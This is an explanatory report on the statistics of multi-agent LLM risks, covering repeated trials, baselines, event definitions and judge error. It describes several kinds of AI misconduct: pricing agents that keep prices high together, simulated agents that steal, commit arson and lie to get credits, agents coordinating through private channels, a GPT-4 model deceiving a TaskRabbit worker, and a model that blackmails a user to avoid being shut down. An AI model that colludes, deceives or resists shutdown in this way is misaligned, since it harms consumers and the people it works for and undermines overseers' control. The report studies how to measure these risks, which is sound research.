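# Are multi-agent LLM risks rare or systematic? Measuring collective failures across repeated trials

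## What it means for a collective risk to be rare or systematic

Collective risks of AI agents are harmful outcomes that arise from how several agents affect one another, and testing each agent alone may never reveal them. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) write in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". For example, agents that set prices for rival shops may keep those prices high together, and a group of agents may settle on a wrong answer because most of its members started with it.

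Experiments have shown that collective failures can happen in multi-agent LLM systems. How often they happen, and under what circumstances, has to be measured. Such failures are usually described as "rare" or "systematic", but these words are imprecise, and defining them requires a few basic terms.

### Agents, prompts and runs

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict the next token in a sequence. A token is a word or part of a word, and for the model Claude it is about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The prompt is the text that a person or program gives the model. The model scores every possible next token, converts the scores into probabilities, draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

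Sampling temperature controls how much chance enters the draw. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

If two candidate tokens have scores that differ by one point, the model picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time at a temperature of $T=1$, 88% at $T=0.5$ and 62% at $T=2$. A temperature of zero conventionally means always picking the highest-scoring token, though even that does not make the output fully reproducible, as the programming site Real Python points out. Experimenters cannot always choose the temperature. Anthropic's interface, for example, rejects any value except 1.0 for models released after Claude Opus 4.6.

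An agent is a language model with a role, a goal and the ability to act or send messages over several steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes those steps as a loop in which the model plans, acts through the tools the surrounding software gives it, observes the result and plans again. A program that sends one prompt to a model and prints the reply is not an agent because it has no such loop.

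Two or more agents form a multi-agent system when their actions or messages affect one another. They might interact through chat messages, a file that both can edit, or just a price that both can see. Two copies of one model with the same instructions count as two agents because each works from its own context. Deliberately connected systems were still uncommon in mid-2026. The firms that Reid and colleagues consulted for the 2026 study had plenty of agents but seldom linked them on purpose, except in coding tools that send out worker agents. Much of the evidence on collective behaviour therefore comes from simulations.

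A run (or trial) is one complete execution of a multi-agent system, from a fresh start to its end. A condition is one fixed setting of everything the experimenter controls: models, prompts, incentives, group size, communication and length. An event is the undesirable collective behaviour, defined tightly enough that someone can mark each run as showing it or not. Runs under the same condition still differ, if only because of random draws, so the natural measure is a rate, the probability that a run under a stated condition shows the event.

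### Sellers whose prices rise together

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for two competing firms. Each run lasted 300 periods. In each period, an agent received its cost, the notes it had written to itself the period before, and up to 100 periods of data on both firms' prices and its own sales and profits, and then set a price. The prompt made long-run profit the top priority. It contained no suggestion to collude, punish a rival or avoid price wars, and no hint that the competitor was a machine. The agents could communicate only through their prices.

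Such an experiment compares the agents' prices with the competitive price, which economists call the Bertrand–Nash price. When both firms charge it, neither could earn more by changing its own price alone, if they competed only once. The agents charged more than this. A prompt that repeated the importance of profit led to higher prices than one that mentioned how undercutting sells more goods, and it brought total profits close to what a monopolist would have made. The agents seem to have kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. When Fish and colleagues returned to earlier points in runs and added a sentence about avoiding price wars to an agent's notes, the agent then set higher prices. The main results also held when they repeated the experiment with the much newer GPT-5.2.

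Even in this tidy design, a condition could be defined in more than one way. The experimenters ran each of the two prompts 21 times, but they also varied the currency scale (the same market in units 1, 3.2 or 10 times as large), because they saw no reason to assume that a language model ignores units. Strictly speaking, the experiment had six conditions, one for each combination of prompt and scale, with seven runs each. Anyone who pools them into two conditions assumes that the units make no difference.

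### Frequency within a condition, breadth across conditions

Someone who asks whether this sort of collusion is rare may want to know how often it occurs in repeated runs of the same market (its frequency within a condition) or in how many kinds of market it occurs at all (its breadth). An overall average combines the two, and neither can be recovered from the average alone.

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher sets up five markets, runs each 100 times, and looks for two behaviours: sellers raising prices together, and sellers dividing the customers among themselves.

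| Condition (100 runs each) | Runs with joint price rises | Runs with divided customers |
|---|---|---|
| Two sellers, rival's prices visible | 20 | 100 |
| Two sellers, rival's prices hidden | 20 | 0 |
| Two sellers with short-term goals | 20 | 0 |
| Three sellers | 20 | 0 |
| Five sellers | 20 | 0 |
| All 500 runs | 100 (20%) | 100 (20%) |

The behaviour occurs in 20% of runs in both columns. In one column, every market has a 20% chance of producing it, while in the other, one of the five markets always produces it and the rest never do.

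Another weakness of the average is that it depends on how the experimenter divided the runs among conditions. It equals $\sum_c w_c p_c$, where $p_c$ is the rate in condition $c$ and $w_c$ is that condition's share of the runs. If the first market had 300 runs and the others still had 100 each, the average for divided customers would rise from 20% to 43% without any change in the agents' behaviour, while the average for joint price rises would stay the same. The mix of conditions also matters outside the laboratory. If nine in ten real markets resembled the first one, agents would divide customers in at least 90% of real cases, even though they did so in only one of the five test conditions.

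Published results on pricing agents look much more like the uneven column than the even one. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) ran sellers mainly on the open model DeepSeek-R1 and varied who competed with whom. Two "patient" agents, whose prompts set a long horizon for profit, reached prices 22% above the competitive level, while two short-sighted agents stayed at about 0%. The increase was 10% when a patient agent faced a short-sighted one, and 7% when agents had unequal access to market data. It was 36% with three patient sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. These figures measure how far prices rose, not the share of runs in which they rose, so they show how the effect varies across set-ups but not how often it occurs. The simple average across the ten set-ups in their summary is 12%, which is close to the result for four sellers but far from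 the results for two short-sighted or three patient sellers.

Technical details of a deployment can also matter. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied sellers of identical goods, a market in which many standard pricing algorithms end up pricing near cost. Agents that read the raw record of both sellers' prices and posted a price every period could keep prices above the competitive level when playing against copies of themselves. Agents that read summaries of their own profits, and only periodically issued a set of probabilities over possible prices, drifted towards the competitive level. Both deployments would be described as "LLM pricing agents", but a researcher who tested only one of them, however many times, would learn about the frequency of high prices and not their breadth. Bichler and colleagues call testing every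 combination of conditions infeasible, so any statement about breadth has to list the conditions it covers.

An event is rare if it occurs at a low rate, below a stated threshold, in every condition considered. It is systematic if it recurs at a material rate, above baseline, whenever stated conditions hold. It is widespread if it is systematic in most of a stated set of conditions. The baseline is how often the same outcome occurs without the interaction or cue thought to cause it. If an agent charges high prices in 20% of runs against a rival whose price never moves, then a 20% rate when two agents interact is no evidence that they acted together.

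In the invented table, dividing the customers is systematic when two sellers see each other's prices. It is not widespread, but the four zeros do not make it rare. Joint price rises are widespread, provided that 20% counts as material and the baseline is clearly lower. An event that occurred in one run in a thousand in all five markets would be rare by most people's thresholds. A 3% rate might be too high for "rare" and too low for "material". No general rule sets these thresholds, so anyone who uses the terms has to give the numbers.

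Engineers use "systematic" more strictly. Electropedia's entry *systematic failure* (2014), part of an international vocabulary of electrical engineering, defines the term as a failure "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause", which only a change to the design, manufacturing process, operating procedures or something similar can eliminate. Groups of language models seldom behave that deterministically. In this report, a behaviour that appears in 30% of runs under a stated condition, against a baseline of 2%, is systematic even though most runs don't show it.

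Loose use of "rare" and "systematic" matters most in headline claims. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that harmful group behaviours arise frequently across repeated trials and many conditions, "rather than as rare or pathological cases". This is a claim about both frequency and breadth, and each needs its own evidence.

### Why the difference matters for action

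If an event depends on one condition, whoever controls that condition can prevent the event by changing it. In the invented table, hiding rivals' prices ends the division of customers. Keppo and colleagues apply similar reasoning to competition policy, suggesting that restrictions on data-sharing between firms could make collusion harder to sustain. But a change in the right direction can be too small to help. In their results, going from two sellers to five nearly eliminated the price lift, while going from two to three raised it from 22% to 36%, so a regulator who added one seller because "more competitors help" would have made things worse. The relevant condition may also be outside the operator's control, since a shop can choose its own pricing software but not its rival's.

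An event that occurs at random in every condition offers no such switch. The operator can watch for it and limit the damage, or redesign the system so that the rate falls everywhere. Manufacturers have worked with a similar division for about a century. In NIST's *Process or Product Monitoring and Control*, a handbook chapter from the US standards institute, engineers look for an assignable cause, meaning some specific thing that changed, when a process departs from its usual pattern. But a process can also be predictable and still produce bad results. For that case, NIST's *What to do if "In Control" but Unacceptable?* recommends improving the process itself. The parallel is loose, because a factory compares today's output with last month's rather than one market design with another, but looking for a special cause will not fix a steady 20% failure rate.

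An operator who mistakes one pattern for the other may leave the problem unsolved or waste money on monitoring. Suppose sellers raise prices together in 20% of runs whatever the settings, and an operator rewrites a prompt after seeing it happen. Even if the rewrite has no effect, the next run has an 80% chance of being clean, and the next five runs have a 33% chance of all being clean, so the operator may well conclude that the problem is solved. If the failures instead all occur in one of five markets, an operator who sees only the 20% overall rate may pay to monitor all five, though four of the monitors will never find anything.

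### Frequency is not severity

The discussion so far has not covered how severe an event is. In the 2025 report, Reid and colleagues distinguish a failure mode ("What could happen?") from a risk, which also includes the probability and severity of the consequences. The 2026 study applies this idea to decisions about safeguards. An organisation might accept a higher failure rate with fewer safeguards where the potential harm is minor, but the same failure in a high-stakes setting can justify many more safeguards.

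A rare failure can matter more than a common one. Suppose one collective failure occurs in 20% of runs and costs $100 each time, while another occurs in one run in 10,000 and costs $2 million. The average loss per run is $20 for the common failure and $200 for the rare one. A laboratory that ran the system 500 times would see the common failure about 100 times and would most likely never see the rare one. A company that ran it 1,000 times a day would see the rare failure about every ten days.

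## What a single run can and cannot show

One accurately recorded run in which an event occurs is enough to show that the event is possible under that condition, and to refute any claim that it never happens. For example, if a single pair of pricing agents keeps prices high without exchanging messages, an operator who believes this is impossible is wrong.

A single run, however, gives only a very imprecise estimate of the rate. If the event occurs in that run, the observed rate is 100%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5% to 100%. (A confidence interval is a range computed by a procedure that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments; "Estimating a rate from repeated runs" explains the computation.) The lower end is 2.5% because an event with a true rate below that would appear in a single run less than 2.5% of the time. A single run without the event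 is equally uninformative, with an interval from 0% to 97.5%. For example, a system that fails in 95% of runs still has a 5% chance of completing a single test run without failure.

One run also cannot show that interaction caused the event, because it includes no baseline. The agents might have done the same thing alone. Both intervals assume that the experimenter would have reported the run whatever its outcome, which is often untrue of striking demonstrations.

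### How selection inflates the apparent rate

Suppose an event occurs in 5% of runs and a researcher runs the system 20 times. The probability of seeing the event at least once is

$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^{20} = 0.64.$$

A researcher who publishes only the most striking transcript will therefore have a failure to report 64% of the time, and readers will see only that one run. With 50 attempts, the chance rises to 92%. Even an event that occurs in 1% of runs has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts.

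This can happen without anyone hiding results. If 20 research groups each run the system once, there is the same 64% chance that at least one sees the event, and any group that does can truthfully report that it happened on the first try. Groups that only saw agents divide up work without incident have no reason to post their logs.

Stopping as soon as something happens has a subtler effect. Imagine a researcher who repeats the run until the event appears, stops, and honestly reports one event in $K$ runs. For a true rate $p$, the average of the reported share is

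$$E\left[\frac{1}{K}\right] = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\ln\frac{1}{p},$$

which is 16% when $p$ is 5%. The reported rate is on average three times too high, even though the researcher has disclosed every run. In one case out of 20, the event comes in the first run and the report reads "one out of one".

One risk of trying many prompts and showing only one is that the chosen prompt stood out by luck. Suppose a researcher writes 20 prompts, runs each five times, and the true rate is 5% for all of them. The prompt with the most events will almost certainly have an observed rate of at least 20%, with a 37% chance of 40% or more. In five new runs of that prompt, the rate would usually be lower.

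The other danger is that the prompts really do differ, which repetition will not fix. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) reports an experiment with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Two agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when the prompt presented their persona in a plain format, and 23.0% of the time when it presented a matched persona in a descriptive format. The 95% interval for the difference is 62 to 88 percentage points, so the gap was not due to chance in a few runs. An experimenter who tried both formats and reported only one could present the same model as nearly always cooperative or as mostly uncooperative. Either figure would be accurate for its own format, but readers could wrongly assume that it applied more broadly. They can allow for any of these effects only if they know how many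 runs and prompts the experimenter discarded, which "How to report the findings" covers.

### Emergence World

In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated town built by the startup where they work. Ten agents live there, each with a role such as risk researcher, conflict mediator or community anchor. The town has more than 40 locations, and the agents have more than 120 tools for actions such as moving around, talking, voting and publishing. Agents lose energy constantly and die if it reaches zero. Recharging costs credits, which agents earn by pitching their achievements to one another. They can also steal credits, punch each other and set fire to buildings, though the tool descriptions warn that these acts are illegal. A proposal that wins 70% approval can change the town's rules or remove an agent.

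Emergence AI ran five versions of this town for 15 days each, with identical roles, rules and starting resources. In four versions, one model powered all ten agents (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.1 Fast or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four models. The following totals come from the company's own announcement, *Emergence World*, where "crimes" are mainly punches, thefts and arson.

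| World | Crimes | Survivors (of 10) | Course of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | Agents voted on 58 proposals, with 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | Crime was still rising at the end |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 | 0 | All agents died within about four days |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | Agents neglected their own survival and died within seven days |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | Crime levelled off when seven agents died |

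The count of zero for Claude does not include lying. Akkil and colleagues checked agents' statements against the record of credits and confirmed 18 cases in the Claude world of agents begging for credits while falsely claiming to have none, more than in any other world.

Angelo's *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest* (2026) covered the experiment for Fortune magazine. According to the rest of the headline, Grok committed 180 crimes and went extinct within four days. Angelo described five 15-day simulations and gave crime totals for the four single-model worlds, but did not mention any world being run more than once.

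Emergence AI disclosed that it ran each configuration several times and published figures from one run, which it described as representative. It wrote that specific numbers varied between runs but the overall behaviour of each world was consistent. It also declined to present the results as causal claims about the models.

The research paper repeats the statement, but Akkil and colleagues never say how many times they ran each world, and they give no range, standard deviation or second set of totals. They do not explain how they chose the representative runs, and they released logs only for those runs, so outsiders cannot check the claim of consistency. In their list of limitations, they call the results single-run claims and say they are not a statistical ranking of the models. For the mixed world, the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237 crimes, while the announcement reports 352,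 and neither document explains the difference. The two figures may use different counting rules or come from different runs.

The unreported number of runs matters even if every run ended the same way. If "several" means three and all three Grok worlds died out, the exact 95% confidence interval for the extinction rate would be 29% to 100%. With five extinctions in five runs, it would be 48% to 100%, so Grok worlds could still survive about half the time.

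Comparisons between the models are also less reliable than they appear in the table. Two of the four single-model populations died out and two survived intact. If every population had a 50% chance of dying out regardless of model, an even split would be the most likely result, occurring 38% of the time. The survival figures alone therefore cannot show that the models differ. The models probably do differ, because 0 and 683 crimes are very far apart and the company reports that repeat runs looked similar. But this conclusion depends mostly on the company's report, which is the one part of the evidence that readers cannot inspect.

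A single run is even weaker support for one of the study's main conclusions. Akkil and colleagues argue that an agent's behaviour depends partly on its neighbours, because Claude agents committed no crimes among themselves but did in the mixed world. The evidence is three violations in 8,168 actions by two Claude agents. All three came from one agent, Kade, which threatened a Gemini agent named Flora and stole from it twice after Flora had twice burned down Kade's home. This shows that a Claude agent can retaliate when provoked. The published data contain only one mixed world, so they cannot establish whether Claude agents usually do so.

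### Why identical runs differ

Runs can differ even at a temperature of zero, when the model no longer picks tokens at random. Computers round at every step of a calculation, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of the sum. That order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is processing. The effect is usually far too small to matter, but it can change which token the model picks when two have almost equal scores.

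*Chaos in reason* (2026) examines how a tiny disturbance affects models that write out their reasoning. Two copies of a model at first choose identical tokens after the disturbance, and the difference between their internal states may shrink. Once a single token differs, the copies are continuing different texts, and they diverge quickly.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) is the largest measurement of this effect in agents. It tested three models, each with two scaffolds (the software that connects a model to its tools) and two temperature settings, on SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems in which automated tests check each solution. It ran each of the 12 combinations through the whole benchmark ten times, for 60,000 attempts in total. Most published scores come from a single pass, but the best and worst of the ten passes differed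 by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the combination. The variation persisted at temperature zero, where one model's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%.

Reporting only the best run can also inflate a score. The typical standard deviation was 1.5 points, so if scores are normally distributed, the best of ten runs will on average be about 2.3 points above the mean. Bjarnason and colleagues warn that reported improvements of 2 to 3 points may be just noise.

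Two attempts at the same problem typically diverged within the first 1% of their length. One model's attempts typically diverged at the fifth token at a temperature of 1 and at the 56th at temperature zero, so removing the random draw only delayed the divergence. In one pair of attempts at temperature zero, the model wrote the same 93 tokens in both while planning a change to the web framework Django, then decided to "search" for a piece of code in one and to "check" the source code in the other. After "search", it looked inside one file and inserted the new code in the wrong place. After "check", it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the problem.

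The spread of 2 to 6 points applies to an average over 500 problems, in which most of the luck cancels out. Results on individual problems were much less predictable. For one combination with an average score of 34.4%, Bjarnason and colleagues calculated that five attempts would all succeed on 15.5% of problems and that at least one would succeed on 52.9%. On about 37% of problems, then, the agent would succeed on some attempts and fail on others. A single run of a simulated society is more like one attempt at one problem than a pass through the benchmark, so the larger uncertainty for individual problems is the relevant one.

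All of this concerns single coding agents. In a multi-agent system, what each agent writes enters the others' prompts, so a small difference has more ways to spread, but Bjarnason and colleagues did not measure whether it spreads.

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had three agents talk for 200 rounds without a set topic. They converted the text into numerical representations of its meaning and measured the distance between runs, where 0 means that the runs are alike. At temperature zero, the distance was 0.45 for Phi-4 and 0.27 for GPT-4-mini. At a temperature of 2, it fell to 0.02 and 0.04, though those transcripts contained a lot of barely coherent text. They attribute the differences at temperature zero to the agent names and identifiers, which were different in each run. The agents use these to refer to themselves and one another,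 and further conversation can preserve or amplify the effect.

This account is plausible, but Kong and colleagues did not test names separately, and rounding differences may have contributed. *Prompt Sensitivity of Generative Agents* (2026) did test names in a simulated epidemic and reports that they had no statistically detectable influence on the results. Both findings can be true, because a name may change an individual run without shifting the average over many runs.

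Runs can also differ in detail but agree in outline. Kong and colleagues found that, in their standard set-up, independent conversations stayed fairly close in meaning even as the agents kept introducing new words. This makes Emergence AI's claim that its worlds varied in their numbers but kept their overall character quite believable. Its town also receives live weather, news and internet access, which added variation between repeats. The operators can switch these feeds off, but if they leave them on, a run in another week does not strictly repeat the same condition.

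Emergence AI did not report how many runs it did, but other research groups have. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports eight parallel worlds for each level of social influence and treats the differences between worlds as a result. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reports 30 runs per condition. Those simulations are presumably much cheaper than running ten agents with 120 tools for 15 days, as Emergence AI did. Cost is a fair reason for doing fewer runs, but not for omitting the number of runs from the report.

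### Anecdotes and existence proofs

Researchers have already had this argument about single AI systems. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) examines the evidence for "scheming", meaning that an AI system covertly and strategically pursues goals its developers did not intend. It compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The chimpanzee Washoe became famous for signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, but her researchers picked out such moments from a huge number of signs without counting how often these combinations would arise by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between another chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs, and funding for the field collapsed.

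Summerfield and colleagues see a similar reliance on anecdotes in research on scheming. Their best-known example comes from OpenAI's documentation for GPT-4, which describes the model deceiving a worker on the site TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who retell the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model. Summerfield and colleagues consider examples useful for showing what a behaviour looks like, but they ask researchers to report with each one how often the behaviour occurred and under what circumstances.

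Even when the worry is a worst case, an anecdote is not enough, because one incident doesn't show whether to expect another. If a tennis player calls an opponent's serve out when it was in, the player may be cheating or may have made a mistake. We can't tell which from one call, and we should expect more bad calls if the player is cheating.

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who worked on several of the criticised studies, agreed with much of this in a reply that July. Hubinger wrote that claims about how likely a failure is need control conditions and repeatable measurements. An isolated result without a good control is close to worthless for such claims, in Hubinger's view, because a model will show almost any tendency if prompted to. But Hubinger defended single demonstrations as existence proofs, so long as nobody reads more into them. A single demonstration can show that a model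 has an ability if the behaviour is too sophisticated to arise by luck. It is also enough in red-teaming, where researchers look for failures, because one counterexample disproves the claim that a model always follows its rules.

A study of blackmail that Hubinger worked on shows both the value and the limits of such a search. The researchers gave each model access to a fictional user's emails, which revealed that the user planned to shut the model down and was having an affair. In Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?*, the study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, explains that when a model found a harmless way out, such as emailing the chief executive, the team added a line to the prompt to rule it out. Lynch wanted a demonstration "as shockingly harmful as possible" to educate people about the risk. The model could still have accepted being replaced, so the result shows that blackmail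 is possible. But because the team revised the scenario until the model did something harmful, the result cannot show how common blackmail would be in untuned scenarios. José Orallo, an AI researcher at Cambridge, told Transformer that the right question for safety is "how likely is it, and under what conditions this becomes more likely".

Hubinger and the institute's researchers disagree less than their exchange suggests, because showing that a behaviour can occur is different from measuring how often it does. With collective behaviour, even showing that it can occur takes some care. One run is good evidence that two agents can coordinate in secret if they invent a code and use it to pass hidden messages through a long task, because a working code doesn't arise by accident. But a single run in which two sellers charge the same high price shows very little without a baseline, because each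 might have chosen that price alone.

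## Turning a collective behaviour into an event that can be counted

Two people can read the same transcript and disagree about whether the agents colluded, because "collusion" can mean anything from an explicit agreement to a price that stays oddly high. Researchers need to set a rule for what counts as collusion before the runs begin.

### From a loose word to a rule

A rule for counting a collective behaviour specifies an outcome to measure, a threshold, a time window and the level at which to count. With two pricing agents, for example, a run could count as an event if the sellers' average price is at least 10% above the competitive price in each of the last four periods. This rule covers only prices. A researcher interested in explicit agreements would look for them in the agents' messages, and might get a very different count from the same runs.

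The table gives invented average prices from five runs of eight periods, in a market where the competitive price is $10.

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10.0 | 10.4 | 11.2 | 11.6 | 11.8 | 11.9 | 12.0 | 11.9 |
| B | 12.5 | 12.0 | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.5 | 10.2 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| C | 10.2 | 10.6 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 | 10.9 |
| D | 10.0 | 10.1 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 | 10.1 | 10.0 |
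| E | 10.1 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 11.1 | 11.1 | 11.2 | 11.1 | 11.2 |

Under the 10% rule, runs A and E show the event. A threshold of 8% adds run C, and a threshold of 15% leaves only run A. If the researcher keeps 10% but counts any run that reached it in even one period, B and D count too, although the sellers in B soon undercut each other and D had a single spike. The same five runs can give a rate of 20%, 40%, 60% or 80%, and a researcher who picks the rule after seeing the prices can end up with any of these. One safeguard is to choose the rule by testing several on a few pilot runs, then leave those runs out of the count.

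The window should depend on the harm. Customers lose little from one expensive period, so a pricing rule can require high prices to last. Agents that conspire to delete a company's backups need to succeed only once to cause harm, so a rule for that behaviour should count any occurrence. However, such a rule makes long runs look worse than short ones, simply because they give the behaviour more chances to occur.

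Recording how far prices rose, as well as whether they passed the 10% threshold, lets readers apply a threshold of their own. Over the last four periods, the average price was 19% above the competitive level in run A, 2% in B, 9% in C, 0.5% in D and 11.5% in E. C and E were nearly alike, even though the 10% rule separates them. The yes-or-no event is still useful, because an average increase of 8% across runs could mean a small increase in every run or a large one in a few.

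Whether to count messages, agents or runs matters just as much. Suppose that four agents exchange 200 messages in each of ten runs, and that in one run two of them send 40 messages about fixing prices. Then 2% of messages, 5% of agents and 10% of runs show the behaviour. All three figures are correct, but only the runs are independent. Once one agent has proposed a deal, the replies will be about the deal, so 40 messages from one conversation are much weaker evidence than 40 separate conversations.

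### Showing that the behaviour is collective

The simplest baseline for showing that agents influenced one another is the same model working alone on the same task. When the task needs several agents, the researcher can keep them all but cut off their communication. A finer control is a neutral cue, which keeps the messages but removes the content suspected of influencing the agents. For instance, to test whether a wrong majority sways an agent, one could compare an agent that sees the majority's answer with one that receives equally long messages that state no answer. Theory sometimes supplies a benchmark, such as the competitive price in pricing experiments.

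*MAEBE* (Erisken, Gothard and colleagues, 2025) used the first kind of baseline to study moral judgements. It gave six models 90 statements about dilemmas, such as whether a severe harm is justified if it saves many people, and asked how much they agreed on a scale from 1 to 7. Each model answered every statement 12 times alone. It also answered in groups of six copies of itself, which took turns in a shared chat for four rounds. Each statement and repeat used a new group. The models answering alone received the same prompt as the groups, which meant they were falsely told they were in a group, so the prompt's wording could not explain any difference in the answers.

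They also checked whether the first agent to speak in each group, which had not yet seen any other answers, responded like an isolated model. They detected no difference for any model, so differences that appeared later in the conversation probably came from the conversation itself.

The later differences were mostly small, with one substantial effect, for Llama with the reversed wording. Erisken and colleagues made 12 comparisons between final group answers and isolated answers, one for each model under each of two wordings of the statements. They describe two thirds of these as statistically different, but only six have p-values clearly below the usual 0.05 cut-off. Their test also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because it treated each agent's final answer as a separate observation. There were up to 6,480 answers per comparison, but they came from at most 1,080 conversations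 in which agents had read one another's answers.

Any event rule should also cover unusable output, which is another problem with the Llama result. Only 2,729 of a possible 6,480 final answers from the Llama groups entered that comparison. Llama agents often wrote that the group had already agreed and needed no further discussion, and the analysis excluded these replies as off-topic. Excluding them could distort a study of agreement, because agents that had agreed were more likely to drop out of the data.

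*Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines a theoretical benchmark with an experimental control. In one of its tasks, each agent acts for a software engineer and claims a job from a shared list. A formula scores every possible allocation, so the researchers can find the best one and measure the group's "regret", which is how far its score falls below the best. They also calculate each agent's own regret, which is how much more credit it could have earned by choosing differently while the others kept their choices. If two agents help each other at the expense of the rest, the pair should have less regret than the others. The "coalition advantage" is the other agents' average regret minus the pair's.

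Agents can miss the optimum because they collude or because they are bad at the task, so the benchmark alone cannot identify collusion. Nakamura and colleagues therefore ran 19 models on the same ten random seeds with and without a private channel between two randomly chosen agents. The task instructions were the same in both conditions and did not hint that the pair should collude.

Adding the channel increased the coalition advantage in 11 of the 19 models. This does not show that most models colluded, because the threshold was zero and even a tiny increase counted. If the channel had no effect and each model was equally likely to move up or down, at least 11 would move up 32% of the time. The continuous measure is more informative. The average increase was 0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.52 to 1.19, so the experiment did not show that pairs generally gained from the channel. However,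 a language-model judge rated the agents' messages 0.51 points more collusive with the channel on a scale from 0 to 5, with an interval from 0.35 to 0.71. Whether a study finds an effect here therefore depends on whether it measures messages or actions.

Nakamura and colleagues then extended the test of GPT-4.1-mini from 10 to 50 seeds. Its coalition advantage rose by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. They call this exploratory because they picked the model for its earlier result, which was one of the larger increases. If the 50 seeds include the original 10, the estimate is probably somewhat too high.

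Even this careful control changes two things at once, because a private channel gives the pair both secrecy and more room to talk. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the two effects. Adding a channel that every agent could read would help separate them.

### Behaviour that the prompt asks for

In another condition, *Colosseum* instructed the two agents to maximise their combined reward. The coalition advantage then rose in 15 of the 19 models, and the judge's score rose by at least one point in 15. Without the instruction, the judge's score rose that much in only two models. The prompted results are relevant when someone deploys agents with a hidden agenda or an attacker rewrites their instructions, while the unprompted results are relevant to whether ordinary agents will collude by themselves when an operator connects them.

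Instructions can also encourage a behaviour without naming it. The prompt in *MAEBE* told agents that they could adopt another agent's answer if its reasoning was stronger. Erisken and colleagues chose this prompt because it led most groups to converge, so the convergence rate is partly a result of the design. A language-model judge then classified the reasons agents gave, and attributed 62.8% of the relevant responses to "peer pressure" for Claude 3.5 Haiku but 0.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The judge's list of telltale phrases for peer pressure included "others make a good point", which an agent would also write if a good argument had persuaded it. *MAEBE* reports no comparison of these labels with human ones, so the percentages may mix pressure with persuasion.

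### When the judge makes mistakes

When a program can decide whether an event happened, such as whether prices exceeded a threshold, it is usually a better judge than a language model. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (Im, 2026) tested this on 2,160 customer-service conversations in which single agents could change airline bookings and retail orders. A language-model judge that assessed the same conversation twice gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the benchmark's own scoring, which checks the final state of the database, in only 56.2% of conversations. In 11 conversations, human annotators confirmed that the agent had made a change that the rules forbade. The judge passed at least ten of these, which shows that a highly consistent judge can still be wrong. A stronger model passed six. A simple program that compared whether a change was allowed with whether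 one had happened caught all 11, although it relied on the benchmark's answer key, which a real company would not have.

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of runs with the event that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of runs without the event that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate mixes correct flags with false ones:

$$\text{observed rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \text{true rate} + (1 - \text{specificity})(1 - \text{true rate}).$$

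Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s for imperfect medical tests, and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language-model judges:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{observed rate} + \text{specificity} - 1}{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1}.$$

Suppose that a judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and flags 8% of runs. The corrected rate is

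$$\frac{0.08 + 0.95 - 1}{0.90 + 0.95 - 1} = \frac{0.03}{0.85} \approx 3.5\%,$$

less than half of what the judge reported. In 1,000 runs, about 35 would show the event, and the judge would flag 32 of those. It would also flag 48 of the 965 clean runs. Most of the 80 flags would be false, even though the judge is right about 95% of the time.

When events are rare, most of the runs flagged are false positives because there are so many clean runs to misjudge. If the event occurred in only one of 1,000 runs, this judge would still flag about 51. Its raw figure is too high whenever the true rate is below one third. Above that, the figure is too low because missed events outnumber false positives.

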